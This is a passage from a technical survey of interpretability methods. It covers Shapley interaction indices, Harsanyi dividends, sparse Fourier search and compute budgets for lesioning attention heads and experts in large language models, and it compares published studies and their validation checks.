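The weights come from treating $i$ and $j$ as one unit, which leaves $n-1$ units to put in order. The fraction is the share of those orders in which exactly the units in $S$ return before the pair. In the three-unit example there is only one other unit, so the index is the average of two numbers:

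| Pair | Interaction with the third unit lesioned | Interaction with the third unit intact | Shapley interaction index |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | −1 | −1/2 |
| A and C | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| B and C | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |

With C intact, the score is 1 with either or both detectors and 0 with neither, so their interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. With C lesioned, no signal reaches the output, so their interaction is zero. A and C have a synergy when B is lesioned, because the network then needs both of them. In the second network, every interaction is zero.

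If an analyst lesioned pairs of units only while the rest of the network was intact, they would find that A and B compensate for each other but miss that both depend on C.

### Harsanyi dividends

Interactions can also involve more than two units. The *Harsanyi dividend* of a set of units, named after the game theorist John Harsanyi, is the part of its score that no smaller set within it accounts for:

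$$w(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T)$$

In the three-unit example, no unit scores anything alone, so the dividends of single units are zero. The pairs {A, C} and {B, C} each score 1, so each has a dividend of 1. The dividends of these two pairs add up to 2, but the whole network scores only 1, so the dividend of {A, B, C} is −1. If each letter stands for 1 when its unit is intact and 0 when it is lesioned, the score is

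$$v = AC + BC - ABC$$

The Shapley value divides each dividend equally among the members of its set, a theorem that *Diagnosing the Compositional Knowledge of Vision Language Models from a Game-Theoretic View* (2024) restates. A gets half of the dividend of {A, C} and a third of the dividend of {A, B, C}, which makes 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. B gets the same, and C gets 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3. The interaction index also follows from the dividends:

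$$I_{ij} = \sum_{S \supseteq \{i,j\}} \frac{w(S)}{|S|-1}$$

For A and B, this gives 0 + (−1)/2 = −1/2. The dividend of the pair {A, B} is zero because it describes a network in which C is lesioned. The redundancy appears only in the dividend of all three units, so an analyst who calculated dividends only for single units and pairs would miss it. They would give A and B values of 1/2 each and C a value of 1. These values add up to 2, twice the actual score.

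A network of $n$ units has $2^n$ dividends, so they can be calculated exactly only when $n$ is small. In *Cooperative or Competitive?*, Qu, Yu and colleagues (2025) analysed language models of 7 to 32 billion parameters one layer at a time. They combined the attention heads in each layer into eight groups, so each layer had only 256 possible sets of intact groups. They lesioned a group by making its heads spread their attention almost evenly over the text, and scored the model by the log-odds of the right answer. A few sets of groups had large positive dividends, most had dividends near zero, and some had negative ones.

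Qu and colleagues then used the dividends to improve the models. In each layer, they left the set of heads with the largest dividend unchanged and reduced very strong attention to single words in the other heads. Llama-3.1-8B's average accuracy on eight text classification tasks rose from 66.5% to 77.0%. On multiple-choice tasks, adjusting every head did worse than no adjustment, so it mattered which heads were exempt. The adjustment also raised the total of each layer's dividends. The paper interprets this as more cooperation, but that does not follow, because the total equals the difference between the intact and fully lesioned scores, which can grow even if every group acts independently.

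### Pairs of connections in the Space Invaders network

Fakhar and Hilgetag measured interactions between the 51 connections of their game-playing network with *pairwise causal interaction analysis*, which combines three MSA estimates for each pair. The first treats the two connections as one unit and estimates their joint value. The second estimates the value of $i$ with $j$ lesioned throughout, and the third the value of $j$ with $i$ lesioned throughout. The interaction is

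$$I_{ij} = \gamma_{(ij)} - \gamma_{i \mid j\text{ lesioned}} - \gamma_{j \mid i\text{ lesioned}}$$

With exact values, this equals the Shapley interaction index. For A and B in the three-unit example, all three terms are 1/2, so the result is again −1/2.

The 51 connections form 1,275 pairs. With 1,000 random orders per pair, two runs per order and 16 games per run, the joint values alone would take about 41 million games, compared with 1.1 million for the ordinary MSA. Fakhar and Hilgetag therefore used 100 orders instead of 1,000, which makes the standard error of each estimate about 3.2 times as large. Combining three independent estimates with similar errors makes the error of the result larger by another factor of 1.7. Using the same intact sets for all three estimates would usually reduce this error, because much of the variation would cancel.

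To limit false positives, they kept only interactions more than two standard deviations from the mean. They acknowledge that this threshold is arbitrary and affects how many paradoxical effects they found. If all 1,275 values were normally distributed noise, about 58 would pass. The threshold can also exclude real interactions, because a few very large ones increase the standard deviation.

The strongest interaction was a synergy between the self-loop of neuron 0 and its input from neuron −4, the two connections behind the freezing described earlier. In the simplified version of that experiment, the interaction is 1 − 0 − 1 + 1 = 1, even though the pair's joint contribution is zero. A positive interaction can therefore mean either that two units produce something together or that one prevents harm the other would do. The separate terms distinguish these cases. Here the input contributes −1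 when the self-loop is cut, so the self-loop prevents harm.

Fakhar and Hilgetag say a connection shows a Sprague effect if, on average, it lowers the score when another connection is lesioned and raises it when the other is intact. Most of the effects they found were between synergistic pairs. In the simplified version, the input lowers the score when the self-loop is lesioned but makes no difference when it is intact, so it meets only the first condition. The estimate for the second condition will be close to zero for a connection like this, and the connection will count as showing a Sprague effect if that estimate happens to be positive. 100 orders may be too few to settle this.

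### Finding interactions without testing every pair

A network of $n$ units has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, which is 32,640 for 256 units. Measuring each pair on 1,000 intact sets, with four runs per set, would require 131 million runs. At three seconds per run, the time Mixtral needed for each lesion set, this would take more than 12 years. A network of 256 units also has 2.8 million sets of three units.

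Sparse methods avoid this by assuming that only a few interactions are large. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, write the score as a Fourier transform over sets of units:

$$v(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq N} (-1)^{|S \cap T|} F(T)$$

The coefficient $F(T)$ measures how much the score depends on whether an odd or even number of the units in $T$ are intact. For a pair, $4F(\{i,j\})$ is the average of $\Delta_{ij}(S)$ with all intact sets weighted equally. In the three-unit example, $F$ is −1/8 for A and B and 1/8 for A and C, which gives interactions of −1/2 and 1/2, the same as the Shapley index. Fourier coefficients are less sensitive to noise than dividends because they are averages, while the dividend of ten units adds and subtracts 1,024 scores and so accumulates their errors.

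SPEX finds the large coefficients in three steps:

1. It chooses lesion sets whose scores reveal the totals of 256 groups of coefficients. If few coefficients are large, most groups contain at most one large coefficient.
2. It repeats the runs with certain units switched from intact to lesioned, or the reverse. A coefficient changes sign if its set contains an odd number of switched units, so the pattern of signs identifies the set. An error-correcting code determines which units to switch, which allows the method to tolerate some noise.
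3. It subtracts the coefficients it has found and searches the groups again for others.

With the settings Kang and colleagues used, the search takes about $3 \cdot 256 \cdot 5\log_2 n$ runs for $n$ units, or 31,000 when $n = 256$. That is slightly fewer than the number of pairs, even though the search also covers sets of up to five units, of which there are billions.

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on the words and sentences of a prompt. In "Her acting never fails to impress", they found that "never" and "fails" are positive only in combination, while methods that ignore interactions credited each word separately. Each lesion set in SPEX disables about half of the units. A text with half its words masked may still be partly readable, but a network with half its units lesioned often stops working, so these results may not hold for a whole network.

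*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needed about a tenth as many runs for equally accurate predictions. The researchers noticed that when a group of units has a large interaction, its subsets usually have large effects too. If three words interact strongly, for example, pairs of those words usually do too. ProxySPEX scores random lesion sets, fits boosted trees to the scores, and calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly. On the two tasks where the researchers tested this, keeping about 200 coefficients preserved the trees' accuracy.

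Decision trees are suited to interactions in which at least one unit also has an effect alone, because they choose one unit at a time. If unit A has some effect alone, a tree can split on A first and then on B to capture how A's effect depends on B. If units matter only in combination, no first split is useful. In simulations where five units interacted and smaller sets had no effect, the trees performed poorly.

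### Attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B

Butler and colleagues also applied ProxySPEX to the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on multiple-choice questions about US history. They analysed three groups of layers separately:

| Part of the experiment | Design |
|---|---|
| Layers | 1–3, 14–16 and 30–32 |
| Units | 96 heads in each group of layers |
| Lesion | Zeroing, with the layer's remaining heads scaled up to compensate |
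| Score | Accuracy on 120 questions |
| Runs | 5,000 random lesion sets per group |
| Time | About 2.5 hours per group on one H100 graphics processor |
| Test | Accuracy on the other 111 questions after removing heads |

For each group of layers, they used the fitted model to choose which heads to keep. They compared this set with one chosen using a lasso, which has no interaction terms, and with the best of 5,000 random sets of the same size. ProxySPEX had the highest test accuracy in all three groups and at every number of heads tested. Each test question changes accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, so small differences between the methods are uncertain.

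Interactions also accounted for more of the variation in accuracy in deeper layers, especially interactions within a layer. Some of these may have been created by the lesioning method, which scales up the remaining heads to compensate for those set to zero. Suppose a layer has two heads that add 1 and 3 to its output. Their intact total is 4. Zeroing one head and doubling the other gives 2 or 6, and zeroing both gives 0. The interaction is then 4 − 2 − 6 + 0 = −4, even though the heads' contributions just add together. The researchers used the same scaling in all three groups, so the scaling alone does not explain why the deeper layers differed.

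The experiment avoided heavy damage by lesioning only about 48 of the model's 1,024 heads at a time. But it covered less than 3% of the pairs of heads, and no pairs with one head in an early layer and the other in a late layer. An analyst looking for backups in distant layers would have to choose units from both early and late layers.

### Off-diagonal curvature

Gradients offer another way to estimate interactions. If an analyst patches or lesions units $i$ and $j$ together, the second-order Taylor expansion gives

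$$\Delta_{\text{joint}} - \Delta_i - \Delta_j \approx \delta_i^{\top} H_{ij}\, \delta_j$$

$H_{ij}$ is the off-diagonal block of the full Hessian that contains the second derivatives of the score with respect to one activation in $i$ and one in $j$. Zhang and Wang's correction to attribution patching uses only the diagonal blocks, $H_{ii}$, so adding up the corrected effects leaves out every interaction between units.

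The three-unit example shows what this omits. With dials, its score was $c(a+b-ab)$, which is a straight line in each dial separately, so the diagonal terms are zero. The derivative with respect to both $a$ and $b$ is $-c$, or −1 in the intact network. Lesioning changes each dial by −1, so the estimated interaction is (−1)(−1)(−1) = −1, which is exactly the redundancy with C intact. Averaging the mixed derivatives while turning all three dials together gives the interaction indices:

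$$\int_0^1 (-t)\,dt = -\frac{1}{2}, \qquad \int_0^1 (1-t)\,dt = \frac{1}{2}$$

The first integral is for the pair A and B, and the second is for either detector paired with C. As with gradients for single units, the result depends on how the network responds to partial activations. If the network computes $c \cdot \min(1, a+b)$ instead, the mixed derivative for A and B is zero in the intact network, so it does not reveal the backup.

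Zhang and Wang estimate that measuring all the off-diagonal terms for $n$ units takes on the order of $n^2$ Hessian-vector products. An analyst who gives every unit a dial needs only about $n$, because differentiating one dial's gradient with respect to all the dials gives that unit's interactions with every other unit. For 256 units, this means 256 second backward passes instead of a separate calculation for each of the 32,640 pairs. As with single units, the analyst should check a sample of the estimates with real lesions.

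### Shared information is not a causal interaction

Bouchaffra (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, also calculates Harsanyi dividends for attention heads, but without lesions. The study recorded which positions in the text each head attended to most on 500 mathematics problems. In place of a score, it used the entropy of these records, which measures how much they vary. The dividend of two heads is then

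$$H_i + H_j - H_{ij}$$

where $H_i$ and $H_j$ are the entropies of the separate records and $H_{ij}$ is the entropy of the two together. This is their *mutual information*, or how much one head's record reveals about the other's. It is never negative, so it cannot distinguish synergy from redundancy as the dividends of Qu and colleagues can.

Mutual information also does not measure an effect on the output. Two heads that always attend to the same word have high mutual information, but their causal interaction is zero if neither affects the output. Heads whose recorded activity is unrelated can still interact strongly if the answer depends on both. Fakhar and Hilgetag likewise warn that their "synergy" and "redundancy" differ from the information-theoretic terms.

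The calculation also has a sign error. Applied to entropies, the dividend formula gives $H_{ij}-H_i-H_j$ for a pair of heads, which is the negative of their mutual information. Bouchaffra reverses the sign for pairs but not for single heads, so sharing information raises a head's importance. For example, two identical heads with an entropy of 1 each have a joint entropy of 1, so their Shapley values should be 1/2 each, but the paper's formula gives 1.5 each.

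The sample of 500 examples is also too small. The highest entropy it can produce is the natural logarithm of 500, about 6.215. If each head's record is different on every example, all three entropies equal this maximum, and so does the estimated mutual information, even if the heads are unrelated. This could explain why almost every pair of heads in BERT's first layer has a dividend of about 6.215, which the paper attributes to redundancy. The negative dividends that the paper reports for sets of three heads could arise in the same way.

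The resulting ranking still has some practical value. Removing the lowest-ranked 20% of heads in GPT-2 raised perplexity from 28.4 to 33.4, compared with about 38.0 for random heads. Random choices sometimes did better when about 12% of heads or fewer were removed.

*A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) uses a more detailed measure, which estimates synergy and redundancy as separate quantities from the heads' activations over time. In Gemma 3 4B and several other models, the most synergistic heads were in the middle layers. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) describes a lesion test in which removing synergistic heads harmed performance on complex tasks more than removing redundant ones. This links the statistical measure to behaviour, but removing synergistic heads could do more damage simply because each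 one matters more individually.

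## How large a network each method can analyse

The time an analysis takes is the number of runs multiplied by the time per run. The number of runs depends on how many units the analyst defines, while the number of parameters mainly affects the time per run. Mixtral has more than 500 times as many parameters as the vision transformer ViT-B/16, but Dixit and colleagues divided Mixtral into 256 experts, while Shah and colleagues divided ViT-B/16 into 82,944 rows of weights. Lesioning every unit once would therefore take 324 times as many runs for ViT-B/16 as for Mixtral. Even if each run took a tenth as long, ViT-B/16 would take about 32 times as long to analyse.

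### The price of a run

A forward pass takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. One run therefore takes roughly

$$T = \frac{2Pq}{F}$$

seconds, where $P$ is the number of parameters in use, $q$ is the number of tokens in the test prompts, and $F$ is the number of operations per second that the hardware achieves. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 20,000 tokens of prompts, this is about one second on an H100 graphics processor working at a third of its maximum speed.

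In a model with experts, $P$ includes only the experts that process each token. *Assembly of Experts* (2025) gives Mixtral's size as 46.7 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active. A run therefore takes about as much arithmetic as a run of an ordinary 13-billion-parameter model, although all 46.7 billion parameters must fit in memory. Dixit and colleagues use a figure of 56 billion, which comes from multiplying out the name "8x7B" and so counts the experts' shared weights several times.

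The formula underestimates the running time when the model writes a long answer, because the model produces one token at a time and the hardware spends most of its time loading weights. Scoring the probability of a fixed answer is much faster, so changing the score can save as much time as changing the method.

Single lesions can also take less computation than other runs. Lesioning a head in layer 20 does not change the activations of the first 19 layers, so an analyst who has stored them can start from layer 20. If the units are spread evenly over the layers, this halves the average computation per lesion. Random lesion sets usually include a unit in one of the first layers, so almost none of the stored activations can be reused.

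### A budget for 1,024 attention heads

Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads. When Butler and colleagues lesioned some of them, 5,000 runs on 120 multiple-choice questions took about 2.5 hours on one H100, or 1.8 seconds per run. The table uses this time per run to estimate how long each method would take to analyse all the heads. Here $n$ is the number of units, and $m$ is the number of orders in permutation sampling or the number of lesion sets in a regression.

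| Method | Number of runs | Runs for 1,024 heads | Time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full enumeration | $2^n$ | about $10^{308}$ | Impossible |
| Single lesions | $n$ | 1,024 | 31 minutes |
| Permutation sampling, 1,000 orders | $mn$ | 1,024,000 | 21 days |
| Regression, 5 lesion sets per head | $m$ | 5,120 | 2.6 hours |
| Regression with boosted trees, 40 lesion sets per head | $m$ | 40,960 | 20 hours |
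| ProxySPEX, including interactions | $2n\log_2 n$ to $8n\log_2 n$ | 20,480 to 81,920 | 10 to 41 hours |
| Sparse regression | $m$ | 100 to 400 | 3 to 12 minutes |
| Attribution patching | 3 passes per pair of prompts | Equivalent to about 4 | 7 seconds |

Every method that lesions units also needs one run of the intact network. The range for ProxySPEX is the one Butler and colleagues used on the words and sentences of prompts, and they describe it as a heuristic. In the table, a backward pass for attribution patching equals two forward passes.

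Permutation sampling would take 21 days on one processor, but the orders are independent, so 64 processors could finish in eight hours by running them in parallel. Sampling only a hundred orders would take about two days on one processor. That is enough orders to identify heads that account for a tenth or more of the score, but not to rank the rest.

Attribution patching cannot use accuracy as the score, because the gradient of accuracy is zero almost everywhere. The analyst would have to use the logit margin or the loss instead, which may rank the heads differently.

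### Fewer runs than units

Sparse regression is the only lesioning method in the table that takes fewer runs than there are heads. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, tested it on six models. They zeroed random sets of heads, making sure that each head was lesioned about equally often, and fitted a lasso to the resulting accuracies. If only $k$ heads matter and their effects add up, the number of runs needs to grow only in proportion to

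$$k\log\frac{n}{k}$$

For five important heads, going from 1,024 heads to the 1,920 of Qwen2.5-14B, the largest model they tested, increases this by only about 12%.

They compared sparse regression with single lesions and with a greedy search, which lesions each head in turn, keeps the most damaging lesion, and repeats until it has chosen five heads. They measured accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems. In Llama-3.1-8B, lesioning the five heads from the greedy search lowered accuracy by 55.4 percentage points, after 5,120 runs. Lesioning the five heads with the largest single-lesion effects lowered it by 47.9 points, after 1,024 runs. Sparse regression reached 48.4 points with 100 runs, but averaged 40.6 over three random seeds. With 300 runs, the average rose to 52.4.

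These savings matter most when runs are slow. If the model had to write out its solutions and each run took 30 seconds, the greedy search would take 43 hours and 100 runs would take 50 minutes.

The method is less reliable at identifying particular heads. With 100 runs, it found on average one of the two heads with the largest single-lesion effects and a third of the top five. With 300 runs, it found about half of the top five. Bair and colleagues explain that two heads, one in layer 15 and one in layer 16, cause most of the damage, so the rest of the list is largely noise. The method is accurate enough for disabling a skill, but not for listing all the heads involved. Like other linear fits, the regression can also miss heads that compensate for each other's loss.

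Bair and colleagues also compared their method with ProxySPEX. Each method found five heads whose removal lowered accuracy by about 41 points. Their method used 300 runs over the whole model, while ProxySPEX used 500 runs over the 96 heads in layers 14 to 16. The comparison provides little evidence about how well the methods find interactions. It also favoured ProxySPEX, because layers 14 to 16 contain both of the dominant heads.

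### Correcting gradients at 8 billion parameters

Corrections that need separate passes for each unit lose much of the speed of attribution patching. Zhang and Wang report that their one-step correction, which uses Hessian-vector products, took 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours per task on models of 8 and 9 billion parameters. They did not run integrated gradients on these models, but they estimate that applying it to one head at a time with ten steps would take about 25 GPU-days per task.

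The estimate of 25 GPU-days (600 GPU-hours) for integrated gradients is at least 21 times the time for the correction, but integrated gradients needs only five times as many backward passes (ten per head instead of two). Zhang and Wang also ran a five-step version of their correction on the same models, which also takes ten backward passes per head. Multiplying the one-step times by five gives 12 to 144 GPU-hours. An efficient implementation of integrated gradients should take roughly as long, so the method is probably feasible at this scale, though slow.

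As with neurons, patching attention heads directly is faster than correcting the estimates of their effects. With 50 prompts, patching every head of Llama-3.1-8B takes 51,200 forward passes, while the one-step correction takes 102,400 backward passes plus the forward passes before them. It therefore makes more sense to screen the heads with the plain gradient and then patch the candidates.

### The largest published analyses

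The table lists large published runs for each kind of method. A dash means that no figure for the whole run is given here.

| Method and source | Network (parameters) | Units | Samples | Hardware and time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full enumeration, Qu and colleagues | Language model (32 billion) | 8 groups of heads in one layer | 256 lesion sets per layer | — |
| Permutation sampling, Dixit and colleagues | Mixtral-8x7B (46.7 billion) | 256 experts | 1,000 orders | One A100, just under 9 days |
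| Permutation sampling with truncation, Ghorbani and Zou | Inception-v3 (24 million) | 17,216 filters | 3,000 orders | 100 machines with 12 cores each, 21 hours |
| Regression, Shah and colleagues | ViT-B/16 (86 million) | 82,944 rows | 200,000 lesion sets | Machines with 9 A100 or V100 processors each |
| Regression, Shah and colleagues | Phi-2 (2.7 billion) | 55,552 blocks of rows | 100,000 lesion sets | Machines with 9 A100 or V100 processors each |
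| Sparse regression, Bair and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B (8 billion) | 1,024 heads | 100 to 400 lesion sets | — |
| Interactions, Butler and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B (8 billion) | 96 heads at a time | 5,000 lesion sets | One H100, 2.5 hours |
| Attribution patching, Kramár and colleagues | Pythia-12B (12 billion) | Neurons and attention units | 3 passes per pair of prompts | — |
| One-step gradient correction, Zhang and Wang | Gemma-2-9B (9 billion) | 672 heads | 2 backward passes per head and prompt | 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours per task, including tasks on Llama-3.1-8B |

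Full enumeration is in principle the most demanding method, but Qu and colleagues could apply it to one of the largest models because they used only eight units per layer. The lesioning study that used the most units was of ViT-B/16, the second-smallest network in the table.

The number of lesion sets can also understate the computation needed for a regression that explains individual predictions. Shah and colleagues analysed 500 questions with Phi-2, so 100,000 lesion sets per question required 50 million forward passes. They found that fewer sets were often enough. For their ResNet-18, using a fifth of the runs reduced the correlation between predicted and measured margins only from about 0.70 to 0.65.

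With tens of thousands of units, fitting the regression also becomes a substantial task. For ViT-B/16, the record of which rows were intact in each run has 16.6 billion entries, which take up 2 gigabytes at one bit each, or 33 gigabytes as the 16-bit numbers graphics processors commonly use. Shah and colleagues fitted the regressions with software written for graphics processors.

Larger open models remain mostly unexplored. *TENP* (2026), which prunes neurons inside experts, reports results for Qwen and DeepSeek models but leaves very large ones such as DeepSeek-V3.2 to future work. Apparently no one has published a multi-lesion analysis of a model with a trillion parameters.

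*Assembly of Experts* reports that DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. A run should therefore take about 2.8 times as much computation as a run of Mixtral, or 8.5 GPU-seconds on the same test. The model has 58 layers with 256 routed experts each, or 14,848 experts in total. A thousand orders would take 14.8 million runs and about four GPU-years. At 4 bits per weight, holding the model in memory would take at least five 80-gigabyte GPUs.

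Most of that increase comes from the number of experts. Dividing each layer's experts into eight groups of 32 would leave 464 units, and a thousand orders would take about 46 GPU-days. Early truncation could reduce this further. A well-equipped laboratory could therefore analyse a trillion-parameter model using coarse units, but the result would not distinguish the experts within a group.

### What complexity theory rules out

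No method can calculate exact Shapley values for every network from only some of the scores. To see why, suppose two networks have the same score for every intact set except one, $S$, where their scores differ by 1. For a unit $i$ outside $S$, their Shapley values then differ by

$$\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}$$

This difference is never zero, so an analyst who skips that run cannot know which value is right. But for a set containing half of 256 units, the difference is only about $10^{-78}$, so the argument rules out getting an exact value without that run but has almost no bearing on useful estimates. Butler and colleagues make the related point that predicting the score is exponentially hard unless one assumes something about its structure.

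Even with the network's weights, Shapley values are hard to calculate without running every lesion set. Xiaotie Deng and Christos Papadimitriou showed in 1994 that calculating them is #P-hard for weighted voting games, in which a coalition wins if its members' votes reach a quota. #P-hard means at least as hard as counting all the ways to make a logical formula true. A neuron that fires when its weighted inputs reach a threshold computes such a game, so the result applies to the Shapley values of its inputs.

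*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies the related task of finding sets of neurons with a particular property. Its results are for multi-layer perceptrons, which consist of plain layers of neurons and also form the feed-forward parts of language models. The table shows some of the problems for a single input.

| Problem | Difficulty |
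|---|---|
| Find at most $u$ neurons that reproduce the output when all others are removed | NP-complete |
| Find at most $u$ neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete |
| Count the sets of at most $u$ neurons that reproduce the output | #P-complete |
| Decide whether the output survives the removal of any $k$ or fewer neurons from a set $H$ | coNP-complete, but feasible when $H$ is small |
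| Find a set that reproduces the output, and one neuron in it whose removal changes the output | Solvable in polynomial time |

No algorithm can solve every instance of an NP-complete or coNP-complete problem in time that grows only as a power of the input's size, unless P = NP. Finding neurons that reproduce the output on every possible input is harder still. Adolfi and colleagues think this helps explain why a set of neurons can appear to account for a behaviour on the test data but fail elsewhere.

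The search remains difficult even when the lesion set is small. Testing every pair among 1,024 heads takes 523,776 runs, or 11 days at 1.8 seconds each. Testing every set of three takes 178 million runs, or ten years. For perceptrons in general, even shallow ones, Adolfi and colleagues' result implies that no algorithm can keep the exponent of $n$ in its running time fixed as $u$ grows, under a standard assumption in complexity theory. A greedy search takes only $un$ runs, but in the three-unit example it would discard both A and B after the first round of single lesions, before testing them together.

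The last problem in the table is easy because the set doesn't have to be the smallest. Suppose the intact network gives the right output and the fully lesioned one does not. If the analyst lesions the units one at a time, in any order, some lesion must change the output from right to wrong. The units intact just before that lesion are a set that works, and the set fails without the unit that the lesion removed. A binary search along the order can find such a lesion in about ten runs for 1,024 heads. However, the set may contain many unnecessary units. In the three-unit example, lesioning C first returns all three units, although either detector could be left out.

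Many automated searches remove one component at a time and keep the removal if the behaviour barely changes. Adolfi and colleagues argue that these searches are suited to finding a working set of components, which is easier than finding the smallest one. This would explain why the sets they find are not the smallest and why their results vary with the settings.

Despite these results, an analyst can still estimate Shapley values by sampling. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees an error below 0.05 for all 1,024 heads, with 95% probability, after 8,497 sampled orders. That requires 8.7 million runs, which is a large number but far fewer than the $2^{1024}$ subsets of heads. Adolfi and colleagues also proved that several of their problems are hard to approximate, but those results concern finding a set close to the smallest possible size, not estimating each unit's average contribution.

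The results also concern the worst case, so they show only that some networks are hard to analyse. Trained networks may have a structure that makes the task easier. For example, if only a few heads matter and their effects are additive, sparse regression finds them quickly. Adolfi and colleagues accept that such structure is possible, but think the evidence so far is against it. For NP-complete problems, they suggest logical satisfiability solvers, which often work well in practice but are not guaranteed to be fast.

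### Choosing a method

The analyst first times a few runs, then divides the available computing time by the average time per run. This gives the number of runs that can be completed, $R$, which the analyst can compare with the number of units. The thresholds below are rough guides based on the sample sizes and errors in the published studies.

| Affordable runs | Suitable method | What it provides |
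|---|---|---|
| $R \ge 2^n$ | Full enumeration | Exact Shapley values and interactions |
| $R \ge 100n$ | Permutation sampling, with up to 1,000 orders if possible | Unbiased Shapley estimates with confidence intervals |
| $R \approx 40n$, with up to a few hundred units | Regression with boosted trees and a correction | Shapley estimates from fewer runs |
| $R$ between $2n$ and $40n$ | Linear regression | Predictions for lesion sets of a similar size, but not Shapley values |
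| $R \approx n$ | Single lesions | Exact effects of one lesion at a time, without backups |
| $R < n$, with gradients | Attribution patching, then real lesions of the top units | A shortlist |
| $R < n$, without gradients | Sparse regression or a search by groups | A shortlist, if few units matter |

Computing gradients requires access to the weights and a score that changes smoothly. An analyst who can only switch experts on and off, or who scores finished text by counting errors, has to use lesions. An analyst who needs exact Shapley values has to reduce the number of units to about 20, either by grouping them or by holding most of them intact, and both change what the values mean.

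At 1.8 seconds per run, one H100 can run Llama-3.1-8B 48,000 times in a day, or 47 times for each of its 1,024 heads. Permutation sampling over all the heads would cover only 47 orders. If the analyst mainly wants to understand the strongest heads, a gradient screen could select 15 of them, and running all 32,768 of their lesion sets would take 16 hours. This gives exact Shapley values for those 15 heads with the others left intact. The screen may have missed heads whose loss other heads can compensate for, so the remaining 15,000 runs are best spent lesioning random groups of the unselected heads, both with the 15 selected heads intact and with them lesioned.

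## Testing an attribution by removing the units it names

An attribution implies predictions about what will happen when someone lesions the units at the top or bottom of its ranking. An analyst can test them with four checks, starting with those that need the fewest new runs:

1. Add up the Shapley values and compare the total with the intact score minus the fully lesioned score.
2. Split the samples into two halves, estimate the values from each half, and compare the two rankings.
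3. Lesion the top-ranked units together. Compare the damage with that from lesioning the same number of random units, of units with large weights, and of units with large single-lesion effects.
4. Repeat the removal with another type of lesion and on new inputs.

### Totals and halves

Checking the total takes at most two new runs. In permutation sampling, the changes along each complete order add up to the total, so a mismatch means the analyst truncated the orders or the code has a bug, such as a lesion that stays in place after its run ends. A match is weak evidence that the shares are right, since four random orders of the three-unit example gave the right total with the wrong shares. The check does not apply to COAR's coefficients, which need not add up to the score.

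Comparing the values estimated from two halves of the sample measures random error. If the two sets of values correlate at $r$, the expected correlation between two full samples is about $2r/(1+r)$, a formula from psychological testing. A correlation of 0.6 between halves therefore implies about 0.75 between full samples. The halves should contain different test items as well as different orders, because two estimates from the same items can agree on a ranking that new items would change.

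Comparing the lists of top units also helps. The *Jaccard index* is the number of units on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of 20 that share 15 units have an index of 15/25, or 0.6. Two random lists of 20 from 256 units would share one or two, for an index of about 0.04.

### Removing the top-ranked filters

Ghorbani and Zou ranked Inception-v3's filters by their estimated values on 25,000 images and tested the ranking on another 25,000. Removing the top 10 of the 17,216 filters lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters did not change accuracy.

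Removing random filters is a weak baseline, because most filters in this network have Shapley values close to zero. Ghorbani and Zou also compared their ranking with one based on neuron conductance, a gradient method that measures how much of the input's effect on the output passes through each neuron. Removing the top 30 filters by Shapley value reduced accuracy to chance, and matching this with the conductance ranking required removing about twice as many. The two methods took similar computing time, 21 and 19 hours.

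They then looked for filters that matter for one class of image, excluding the 20% of filters that contributed most to overall accuracy. The score was the share of that class's images that the network labelled correctly. For carousels, removing the top 10 filters ranked by Shapley value lowered the score to 20%, compared with 64% when the filters were ranked by conductance. With 20 filters removed, the scores were 8% and 40%. The test used only 25 images per class, so each image counts for four percentage points, but the gaps are much larger. Across the four classes they present, the Shapley ranking was also more effective overall than rankings by weight size, response size or single-lesion effect.

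Choosing units by their single-lesion effects can be a strong baseline when a few units dominate. In Bair and colleagues' test on Llama-3.1-8B, removing the five heads with the largest single-lesion effects did nearly as much damage as removing five heads chosen by a greedy search. Without comparing against this baseline, an analyst cannot tell whether the extra runs for Shapley values improved the ranking.

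Removing the lowest-ranked units is a different test, and even exact Shapley values can fail it. Suppose the toy network had nine interchangeable detectors instead of two. Each would have a value of 1/90, and C would have 9/10. The nine lowest-ranked units would be all the detectors, so removing them would lower the score from 1 to 0, even though their values correctly sum to only 1/10. A sharp fall in this test can therefore indicate backup units as well as estimation errors.

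### Experts in Mixtral

Dixit and colleagues ranked Mixtral's experts by their contributions to adding, subtracting and multiplying large numbers. They then tested the ranking on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics word problems. These new inputs make the test demanding, because the model has to understand each problem as well as do the arithmetic.

| Experts removed | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|
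| None | About 65% |
| The lowest-ranked expert | Slightly higher |
| The 5 lowest | Down by 4% on average |
| The 70 lowest | Down by 14% |
| One high-ranked expert | Down by about as much as with the 70 lowest |
| The top 40 | Zero |

The ranking clearly carries over to the word problems, since removing 40 experts from the top did far more damage than removing 70 from the bottom. The slight rise in accuracy after removing the lowest-ranked expert could be chance, because an accuracy near 65% has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points on 1,319 questions, the size of GSM8K's standard test set. Dixit and colleagues suggest that accuracy rose because the router sometimes sends words to an unsuitable expert.

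### Regularisation and weight size

The same researchers removed neurons from digit classifiers with 200 hidden neurons. They trained some networks with a penalty on large weights, a form of regularisation, and others without one. In the penalised networks, removing the top 40 neurons reduced accuracy to chance, while removing only the other 160 had no effect. In the networks without a penalty, removing the top 40 left accuracy at about 50%, and removing only the other 160 reduced accuracy slightly.

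Dixit and colleagues explain the difference by how widely each network spreads its computation. They measure this with

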